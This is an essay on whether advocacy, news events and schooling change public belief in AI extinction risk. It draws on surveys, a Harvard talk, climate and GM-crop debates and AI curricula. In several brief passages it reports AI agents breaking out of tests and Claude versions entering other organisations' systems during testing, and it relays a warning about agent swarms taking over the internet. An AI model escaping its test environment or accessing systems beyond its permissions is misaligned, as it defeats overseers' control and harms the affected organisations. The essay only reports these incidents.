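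Selection can weaken expert agreement as evidence even more than copying does. If an organiser picks ten people because they already agree, their agreement is no evidence that they are right, which is one reason to be wary of long lists of signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor see milder forms of this throughout the field. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and giving a high estimate of doom has become a way for safety advocates to show commitment. Later forecasters can then stay close to the published medians. But few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts simply copy each other.

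The warnings of September 2026 were only partly independent of one another. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton was responding to Hubinger's number, but he wasn't just repeating it, since he had left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Public opinion is even weaker evidence. Talking Points Memo, discussing Politico's September poll on extinction, warns against treating the majority's view as a guide to reality.

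Optimists copy one another too. At the White House, Trump said he didn't know whether AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, "but everyone seems to think it is". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

The independence argument has limits. Someone who checks an argument before repeating it adds a little evidence of her own, so a campaign that explains its reasons does less damage than one that repeats a slogan. Campaigners also want agreement mostly as political support, and a ban would bind companies just as firmly if its supporters had not reached their views independently. But campaigners do need scientists to judge independently, because the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement makes scientists' agreement one condition for lifting the ban it proposes. If campaigners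 or companies had spent years pressing scientists for the answer they wanted, nobody could rely on that agreement.

Silence from campaigners wouldn't produce independent opinions either, because people would still hear about AI from the companies that sell it and the politicians who want to win the AI race. In *'People deserve to know this threat is coming'*, a campaigner told CryptoSlate that governments know enough about superintelligence to race towards it but not enough to see the danger. The industry's critics can hardly dispute its influence, since Prospect complains that the industry has been setting the terms of the debate for years.

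## Whether campaigns or events change minds

Every plan for winning people over depends on them coming to believe the case for AI danger when they hear it, and continuing to believe it. Since 2022, researchers have tested several times whether hearing the case changes people's minds, mostly without a control group, but they have hardly tested whether the change lasts.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The last 13 minutes were for the audience. People answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the two sets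 of answers for 89 of them in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the evening sound more persuasive than it was. Attendees ticked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range. The median therefore had to either stay where it was or jump by 20 points.

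Suppose three out of nine people tick 20–40%, two tick 40–60% and four tick 60–80%. The middle person is in the 40–60% range, so the median is 50%, using the midpoint of the range. If one of the two people in that range moves up to the next, the middle person is now in the 60–80% range and the median rises to 70%. The other eight people haven't changed their minds, and the mean has risen by only about two percentage points.

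At Harvard the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 ticked the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is what one would expect if the talk worked by telling people things they didn't know, and it should encourage campaigners who think lack of awareness is the main obstacle. But the groups are tiny, and people rated their earlier familiarity only after hearing the talk.

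The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Their median estimate of the risk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject before. A mass campaign would have to reach people who would never attend such a talk. The sample may also leave out some people the talk failed to persuade, because 40 people who answered the first survey have no matching answer to the second.

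It is also impossible to tell how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments. People who answer the same question twice in about an hour may change their answer because they have had time to think, or because they can guess which answer the speaker wants. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and think anonymity reduced it. They could have measured it with a control group, for example by allocating seats by lottery and also surveying, at the same two times, the people who didn't get one. A third survey in April would have shown whether the change lasted.

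Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of the talk's effects. The paper reports its full results, including the unflattering ones from the experts, so readers can check them. But a researcher with no stake in the book might have put the six-point rise in the abstract instead of the 20-point one.

### Articles, videos and counterarguments

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, had earlier run similar tests with news coverage. In its first study, a survey company paid ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people to take part, and each group read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is close to the Harvard result.

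The Observatory's headline measure was less informative. Researchers asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, before and after seeing an item, and counted them as more aware if AI appeared on the list or moved up it. By this measure, between 26% and 64% of people became more aware, depending on the item. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI causing human extinction can name AI as a possible cause. The researchers also recorded no effect if AI moved down someone's list, so careless answers could increase a video's apparent success but never reduce it.

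In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven groups of 50 Americans. An item from *The Economist* made 52% of its audience more aware, while two from Fox News did so for about 30%, possibly because people trusted Fox less. Small differences between groups of this size are not meaningful, since 52% and 48% of 50 people differ by only two people. An article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by 11 percentage points. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by about four.

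Neither study had a control group, so the shifts they found could be just an effect of answering the questions twice. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had control groups, and headlines about extinction still made people take the danger slightly more seriously. So a short text can shift beliefs a little.

The effect may be even smaller when people also see counterarguments. AI Impacts showed about 570 people arguments about AI risk. When they saw only the arguments, their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3% on average. When they saw counterarguments as well, more people lowered their estimate than raised it, according to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button also affected both their first estimates and how much they changed them, so such a small average rise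 is hard to take seriously.

The counterargument result is a problem for ControlAI's expectation that it will meet little opposition. A Harvard audience heard objections from a polite moderator, and the speaker could answer each one, but voters would hear them from super PACs.

Specialists seem hard to move by any of these means. Severin Field gave AI experts short readings on safety as part of the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. They liked an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Their concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

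### Agreement and fear as messages

Climate change campaigners have had much longer to test what works, and one of their favourite messages is that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (Sander van der Linden and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that tested this message on 1,104 Americans. People who read it raised their estimate of scientific agreement by more than ten percentage points. They also became slightly more likely to believe in climate change and to worry about it, and people whose beliefs and worry increased tended to support action a little more. The researchers call perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because they think the other changes follow from it.

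Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues ran a much larger version in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 people. They reported their results as *d*, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales:

*d* = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If *d* is 0, the message had no effect on average. If it is 0.5, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 69% of those who didn't.

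The message had a clear effect on what people thought scientists believe, but only a slight effect on what they believed themselves. It had no direct effect on support for public action. A second version, which added that most climate scientists also consider the situation a crisis, was no more effective.

Frightening people appears to work somewhat better. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, which counts against the theory that, as a general rule, reminders of death make people cling to their existing views.

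| Message | What researchers measured | *d* | Share of the comparison group that the average recipient outscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree | Estimate of how far scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Scientists agree | Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–54% |
| Scientists agree | Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Fear, without advice on what to do | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.21 | 58% |
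| Fear, with advice on what to do | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.43 | 67% |

Neither body of research applies easily to AI. Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate works by correcting a mistake, since most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. AI researchers agree on much less, so campaigners have no figure comparable to climate science's 97% to report. Even for climate, telling people about the consensus did not directly increase support for policy.

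The studies of fear mostly concern health, where people can act to reduce the danger, such as by stopping smoking or having an X-ray. Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they also told people that they could protect themselves and how. The effect was also larger for things people need to do only once. People need to sign a petition against superintelligence only once, but it is harder to show them that signing will protect them. Fear works worst on people who feel powerless, like Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told the Associated Press there was nothing he could do to control AI.

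### How quickly the effects fade

In early 2006 the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists decide by lottery when and where his campaign would run about $2 million of advertising. They interviewed voters throughout and published the results in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). The adverts had a strong effect on support for Perry, but most or all of that effect had gone within about a week.

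The effects of arguments last longer. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave thousands of Americans newspaper opinion pieces to read. About half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and most of that half was still there after a month. The effects of conversations may last even longer. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

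The Existential Risk Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, but assumed from earlier research that about half of such effects persist. On that assumption, the 6.8-point rise it measured would shrink to about 3.4 points, and the rise at Harvard would shrink to about three.

The choice of medium therefore matters more than the size of the audience. The formula that funders have used to compare YouTube channels gives a viewer-minute the same weight whether it comes from a 15-second advert or a 40-minute documentary, yet the advert's effects may be gone by the following week. ControlAI's plan to show each person the same advert many times is a sensible response, but the organisation would have to keep paying for it until governments had signed a ban.

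Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election follow their party, an obstacle that AI campaigns don't face yet. Few people have a settled party line on superintelligence, so they may be easier to persuade now than later.

### What moved opinion from 2022 to 2026

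Experiments can show how a message affects people who have agreed to look at it. The most useful record of how everyone else's views have changed comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has asked Americans since December 2022 to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers without being prompted.

| Reading | What had happened since the previous one | Share naming AI |
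|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November | 7% |
| April 2023 | ChatGPT spread; the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter | 12% |
| April 2024 | Leading researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction | 15% |
| December 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares published their book; tens of thousands signed the statement on superintelligence | 24% |
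| August 2026 | Campaigners spent more on adverts and videos; AI agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic | 34% |

The share rose by about 1.25 points a month in the first interval, 0.25 in the second, 0.45 in the third and 1.25 again in the last. The two fast intervals coincide with the arrival of ChatGPT and what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer". The share rose most slowly in the year the researchers and executives signed their statement. Someone might conclude from this alone that events move opinion and statements don't.

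These survey figures are rough. With about 300 people in each survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 24% to 34% almost certainly isn't, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The sample sizes are also uncertain. The Observatory now says each survey covered 300 Americans, but its earlier reports give 500 Americans and Dutch people for the first survey and 350 Americans for the second. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, called the method rough and said some participants hadn't taken every question seriously.

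The participants also come from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. A reader of the Observatory's first study pointed out that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. A constant surplus of liberals wouldn't by itself produce a rise, but it would exaggerate the change in the country as a whole, because liberals' opinions have changed more than other people's. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

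Among all adults, YouGov found less concern about AI over a period when more people were naming it unprompted in the Observatory's surveys. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. YouGov (2025) reported that this had fallen to 37% by March 2025, before rising to 43% in June. Both trends can be real, because the Observatory's question measures how easily AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction, and two more years of headlines could bring it to mind for people who aren't worried about it.

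### The warnings of September 2026

The Observatory took its last reading in August, after the summer's incidents had become public but before the most widely seen warnings so far. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic revealed that three versions of its model, Claude, had got into the systems of three other organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access during tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). In August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the most dangerous level on the company's own scale for hacking ability.

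On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

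Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on getting AI systems to do what people intend, then replied that Coxon was right. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Hubinger said this while he was still leading this research.

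Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, and thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic as its employees have, and asked governments to let companies coordinate and to bring China into an agreement (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said they agreed (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*, 2026).

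The calls for a slowdown were an unusually good test of whether experts can alarm the public by speaking out. The speakers worked inside the companies, their warnings went against their employers' commercial interests, and most Americans said they had followed the calls. In August, 36% of people polled by Ipsos had said AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reported that the figure was 39% by 20 September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

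However, the question was about the effect AI is having now. Someone whom Coxon had persuaded that AI might kill everyone by 2030 could still think it was doing no great harm in 2026. Pollsters asked about extinction later in September, but there were no answers to the same questions from August to compare with. So no one properly measured how the most-watched warning in the history of the subject affected people's fear of extinction.

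### Telling a campaign from an event

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely reported event that pushes an issue onto the public agenda. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they influenced policy more where organised groups were ready to use them. Environmentalists can use an oil spill to demand laws they have wanted for years, but there is no similar lobby for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discusses relief after them.

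On this account, campaigns and events change minds together, and their effects are hard to separate. Most people in Engagious's groups learned of the Hugging Face break-in only from the researchers, so the event needed somebody to spread the news. Coxon's resignation is especially hard to classify because it was both a news event and an attempt to persuade. Amodei gave the July break-in as one of his reasons for writing his September warning.

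*The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power dropped, but no national poll taken afterwards could show how much of the drop was due to the film.

The Observatory's series has the same limitation. Everyone in the country lived through the same incidents and could have seen the same campaigns, so no group was exposed to only one of them. A survey of 30,000 people would measure the rise more precisely but still wouldn't show what caused it.

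A lottery would help. Campaigners could pick half of a set of towns or television markets at random, run their adverts there and hold off in the others. News of an incident reaches both halves, so:

effect of the campaign = rise where the adverts ran − rise where they didn't

Suppose 20% of people in both halves name AI as an extinction threat at the start, and a year later 34% do in the places with adverts and 31% do elsewhere. The campaign caused three points of the 14-point rise in the places with adverts, and the other 11 came from things that happened everywhere, such as incidents, news coverage and videos that spread online. Researchers would need to survey nearly 4,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and more if towns differ a lot from one another. A survey of that size is expensive for the Observatory but cheap for an organisation spending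 millions on adverts.

Perry's campaign used this design in 2006. The Future of Life Institute could have used it for its *Protect What's Human* adverts, which started in five states, if it had chosen those states by lot.

Researchers can't schedule an event such as a resignation, so they have to measure its effect differently. They can interview a few people every day of the year and compare those reached just before the news with those reached just after. They can also survey the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also answered in February and March. A panel like this can show which individuals changed their minds, and it avoids mistaking a more nervous sample for a change in opinion. If a later round asks about extinction in the same words as an earlier one,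 it could show whether people who followed Coxon's story changed more than people who missed it, but the two groups would differ in other ways too, so the comparison would only be suggestive.

### *The Day After*

The closest thing to a historical test came on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film that follows people in and around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, close to half the country. That is as many as saw Coxon's posts in their feeds, but the film's viewers watched for two hours. ABC had announced the date well in advance, so researchers could interview people before the broadcast.

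William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed Americans by telephone shortly before and immediately after *The Day After* was broadcast. They reported in *Before and After The Day After: The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama* (1986) that opinion on nuclear policy had barely moved. Other studies found more of an effect. In *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found some effects on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war, and suggested that both the film and the news coverage around it mattered.

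One explanation is that viewers already believed what the film showed them. Nearly everyone in 1983 thought nuclear war would be horrific, and campaigners for a nuclear freeze had been arguing for years about what to do. A viewer could be shaken by the film and conclude that the country needed either more missiles or fewer. Similarly, someone newly frightened of superintelligence might want a ban, or might want America to build it before China does.

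The studies may also have started too late. Newspapers and churches had discussed the film for weeks, so many people had heard its message before the first interview, and a before-and-after comparison would miss any change that had already happened. ABC also followed the film with a live discussion that included the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wanted disarmament, and Henry Kissinger, who criticized the film, so viewers heard counterarguments the same night.

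The evidence is therefore weak for Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that *The Day After* roused the public, if that means it changed what people wanted their government to do. The film did affect Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Reagan later signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, but historians still disagree about how much the film had to do with it.

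## Whether teaching people more brings agreement

Lessons last longer than adverts, and people may remember them for longer. They also appeal to anyone who assumes that people reject expert views because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them will therefore bring agreement. Researchers call this assumption the deficit model. ControlAI's belief that awareness is the main bottleneck is a version of it. Britain tested the idea on other technologies for years before its scientific institutions turned against it.

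### Britain's turn from teaching to dialogue

In 1985 the Royal Society published *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. The group wanted every pupil to study science until 16, newspapers to carry more coverage of it, and scientists to treat talking to the public as a duty. Part of their motive was economic, since they thought hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry.

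Bodmer's report said that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", and claimed only that it would lead to better-informed decisions. Later critics were therefore a bit unfair to treat the report as the founding text of the deficit model. *Bodmer 2.0*, a post on the newsletter publicstatistic, argues that people widely mischaracterised the report, which made many practical suggestions for engaging politicians, industry and the media. Still, nearly all of the teaching the report proposed went from scientists to everyone else.

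Mad cow disease, or BSE, then damaged the trust on which such teaching depends. British ministers and officials believed the disease posed only a remote risk to people, and they worked hard to prevent an alarmist over-reaction. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that it had probably infected humans. The official inquiry found that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and the public felt betrayed. Brown (2000), the minister responsible, read out these findings in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*.

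People who had believed the official message about beef were worse informed than those who had ignored it. A government that plays down the dangers of AI to avoid a panic would also risk misinforming the people who believe it. A campaigner who taught schoolchildren that AI will kill everyone by 2030 would run the same risk, because the prediction could prove false.

In 2000 a House of Lords committee proposed a different approach. Its inquiry found that the public had a large appetite for popular science and was widely sceptical of what scientists said, which the committee called "a crisis of trust". Lord Jenkin, who had chaired the inquiry, told the Lords a year later that "a new mood of dialogue" had to replace one-way teaching, according to Hansard (2001). The committee also thought that experts often misread objections. People who seem to reject the science may really be objecting to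 experts who treat a question about values as if it were only about science.

The deficit model persisted even in that debate. Lord Winston, a fertility scientist, praised the report but then said that people often object to science less once someone has explained the issues clearly. By 2003 the government had a chance to test this claim, because it had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially.

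### "GM Nation?"

The government gave the organisers of "GM Nation?" £500,000 and a few weeks in the summer of 2003. Six regional debates came first, and local groups then held their own meetings, 675 in all according to McCarthy in the New Zealand Herald. Anyone could attend, and about 37,000 people sent in feedback forms. The organisers also ran ten smaller groups, which they called "narrow but deep", for people who were not strongly involved in the issue. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members looked into the subject between meetings.

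About 54% of the people who took part in the open debate never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, according to a column in The Independent. The official report concluded that people were generally uneasy, that few wanted early commercial growing, and that attitudes hardened as people engaged more. Times Higher Education reported the last finding under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003).

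A separate survey of the wider public found less opposition. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes interviews with 1,363 people, which began as the debate ended. Of these people, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. More than half said they had mixed feelings. Another poll by the same firm had found 46% opposed in June, when the debate was starting. Opposition in the country may therefore have fallen while opponents filled the meetings, but the two surveys had different questionnaires and can't show that the debate caused the drop.

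The obvious explanation for the gap is that people with strong views are the ones who attend public meetings about crops. An independent evaluation in 2004 similarly found that the exercise had failed to reach the disengaged majority and had probably overstated outright opposition, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Public meetings about AI are likely to distort the picture of public opinion in the same way.

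The ten small groups are better evidence of how learning affects opinion, because their members had not volunteered out of conviction and began with no fixed position. Over the two weeks they became more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks and long-term effects on health. They ended up wanting to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of those in the open debate wanted to ban them for good. This fits poorly with the deficit model, which predicts that learning more would reassure people. But there were only ten groups, and they met during a heated national argument.

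Participants also doubted that the debate would affect the decision. The government had never explained how the debate would influence policy, and separate reviews dealt with the science and the economics. Some people concluded that ministers had already made up their minds.

### Knowledge and attitudes in 193 surveys

A national debate is a poor experiment, so researchers have looked for a more general link between what people know about science and what they think of it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included a short true-or-false quiz, with statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made", and asked for opinions about science in general or a particular technology.

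Allum and colleagues compared people of the same age, sex and level of education, and measured the link as follows:

link = expected difference in attitude ÷ difference in knowledge, both in standard deviations

Across all subjects, the correlation between knowledge and attitudes was 0.08, so people who knew more were very slightly more favourable. For general knowledge of science and general attitudes to it, the correlation was 0.14. At that level, someone who scored higher than 84% of people on the quiz would, on average, be more favourable to science than about 56% of people.

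The average hides differences between technologies. Adding up the adjustments that Allum and colleagues estimated for each subject gives these figures:

| Quiz about | Attitude to | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | Science in general | 0.14 |
| Science in general | Nuclear power | 0.12 |
| Science in general | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Science in general | GM food | 0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 |

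General scientific knowledge hardly predicted people's opinions of GM food. Knowledge of genetics predicted them a little better, which suggests that teaching people about the disputed subject matters more than giving them a good general education. People who knew more were slightly less confident that science would solve environmental problems.

Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later studied about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found a positive link in every country except Morocco. The link, at 0.16, was close to the earlier figure for general attitudes. But their measure of knowledge was crude, since one of its three questions was whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

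Neither study shows that teaching people changes their attitudes. People who already like science may read more about it, and Allum and colleagues were careful not to claim a cause. Even if the link were causal, it is too small to bring a divided public into agreement. It could also work against campaigners who want people to view superintelligence less favourably, because people who knew more tended to view science and technology more favourably.

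### When the same facts divide people

In early polls on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, most people knew nothing about it, but those who said they knew something tended to like it. This encouraged its supporters, since it seemed that others would also come to like it as they learned more. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and several colleagues tested this idea with about 1,850 Americans in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

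The researchers asked all participants about their values and gave some of them a balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits to read. Compared with people who had read nothing, readers who valued individual freedom and accepted social hierarchy came to see more benefit than risk, while those with egalitarian and communal values came to see more risk than benefit. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand, yet 90% had an opinion on it, presumably based on their feelings about technology in general.

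The study also explained the polls. People who already liked technology were much more likely to have read about nanotechnology, so commentators had confused cause and effect, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*. Some of the link in Allum and colleagues' surveys could have the same explanation.

*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes an experiment in which people heard arguments from fictional experts. They tended to side with whichever expert seemed to share their values, but their views moved closer together when experts with each set of values appeared on both sides. This is some support for asking both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to sign a declaration about AI. An attempt to reduce the division by describing nanotechnology as a way to deal with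 poisoned water or biological weapons failed. It made people think nanotechnology itself was more dangerous, apparently because their fear of those threats spread to it.

These experiments show that a fair summary can push people's opinions further apart even when no party has taken a position on the subject, which is roughly the case for AI now. But they used short texts and invented experts, and they don't show what a year of lessons would do. Kahan and Rejeski warn against turning the results directly into a communication strategy.

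AI regulation may follow a similar pattern. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. People who looked for information about AI were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned rules. Their support for legal requirements for AI depended much more on how they voted and whether they thought the planned rules were adequate. The survey was done only once, so it can't show what would happen if more people learned about the rules.

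### People who think they know

Teaching is also harder when people don't think they need it. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The whole project covered more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Europe, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019).

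The more strongly people were opposed, the lower they scored on the test and the better they thought they understood the subject. Fernbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in France and Germany, and again for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering. They did not find it for climate change, so the pattern doesn't apply to everyone who disagrees with scientists. One possible reason is that climate opinion in the United States follows party loyalty so closely that knowledge makes less difference.

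A person can fail a genetics quiz and still have a sound objection to GM crops, for example that a few companies would control the seed supply. The study measured people once and taught them nothing, so it doesn't show whether a course in genetics would have softened anyone's opposition. It does suggest that the most confident opponents would be the least likely to take one.

Nobody knows which side of the AI debate would do worse on a test of knowledge. In Severin Field's survey of AI experts, the least worried were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Campaigners like that finding, but a sceptic could write a quiz on how language models work and might get the opposite result. With GM food, there was at least a scientific consensus on safety to test people against, whereas AI experts disagree about the question that a course on extinction risk would have to answer.

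By 2026 the Royal Society was calling the move from teaching to dialogue a dramatic change in how British science deals with the public. Its review of the forty years since Bodmer's report cites a 2025 survey in which 87% of people trusted university scientists. The same survey found the public "very polarised" about the benefits and risks of AI.

### What schools teach about AI

Schools reach nearly everyone, including people who would never attend a meeting or click on a video. They have been quick, by their own standards, to start teaching AI, but very little of what they teach concerns human extinction.

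In May 2025, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a draft framework for AI literacy. It lists 22 competences for primary and secondary pupils, grouped into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils should be able to judge whether to accept what an AI system produces, explain how AI can amplify bias, and describe how much energy it uses. None of the competences covers people losing control of AI.

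Since September 2025, schools in Beijing have had to give pupils at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. The youngest children try out AI tools, older ones learn how the tools work, and the oldest build things with them. National guidance from the same year bars primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own, and warns about privacy and about pupils relying on AI to think for them. China's main purpose in teaching AI is to produce people who are good at it.

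The United States has no national curriculum. President Trump set up a White House task force on AI education in April 2025, with much the same purpose as China's lessons. Many American schools draw on guidelines from a project called AI4K12, which organises the subject into five "big ideas", four about how AI works and the fifth about its effects on society. The American Federation of Teachers opened an academy to train 400,000 teachers in AI over five years, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, with its conditional ban on superintelligence, so it could in principle add that subject to the training.

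The omission has reasons besides industry money. Teachers avoid frightening young children about something that children can't affect. Experts also disagree, and in England the Education Act 1996 requires schools to present opposing political views to pupils in a balanced way. A teacher there could set out the arguments for and against a ban on superintelligence, but could not lawfully promote one side.

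Adults and students can take courses on extinction risk. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs free online courses in which small groups read papers on AI safety and discuss them with a facilitator. Several thousand people have taken part. The Center for AI Safety offers another course, based on a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. Students at universities such as Harvard and MIT run reading groups. In 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a for-credit course on AI safety at Harvard.

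These courses have brought many people into the field, which is what most of them are for. They are little evidence of what would happen in an ordinary classroom, because their students apply to join. Someone who spends eight weeks of evenings reading about AI takeover was probably already worried about it when they started. Compulsory lessons would also have to work on teenagers who don't want to be there.

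### Lessons that spread, and lessons that didn't

The best evidence that school lessons can spread concern comes from coastal North Carolina. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019), by Danielle Lawson and colleagues, compared middle-school science classes that had a special set of lessons on climate change with classes taught as usual. The children who had the lessons also did a local project and interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. The study surveyed 238 pupils and 292 parents about their concern before and after.

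Parents of the children who had the lessons became more concerned than parents in the comparison group. Concern rose most among fathers and conservatives, who had been among the least concerned at the start, and daughters were more persuasive than sons. So the lessons brought parents closer to agreement, whereas the balanced account of nanotechnology had increased disagreement. One explanation is that parents may distrust climate scientists but are unlikely to suspect their own children of having a political agenda.

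The study was small, and its families had agreed to take part and lived where people can see the sea eroding the shore. It measured parents' concern, which is already high for AI, and not whether they ranked the issue above the cost of living. Nobody knows whether children could also raise their parents' concern about extinction risk. Parents can't see signs of superintelligence the way they can see erosion, though an interview about how AI has changed their jobs might be a workable substitute.

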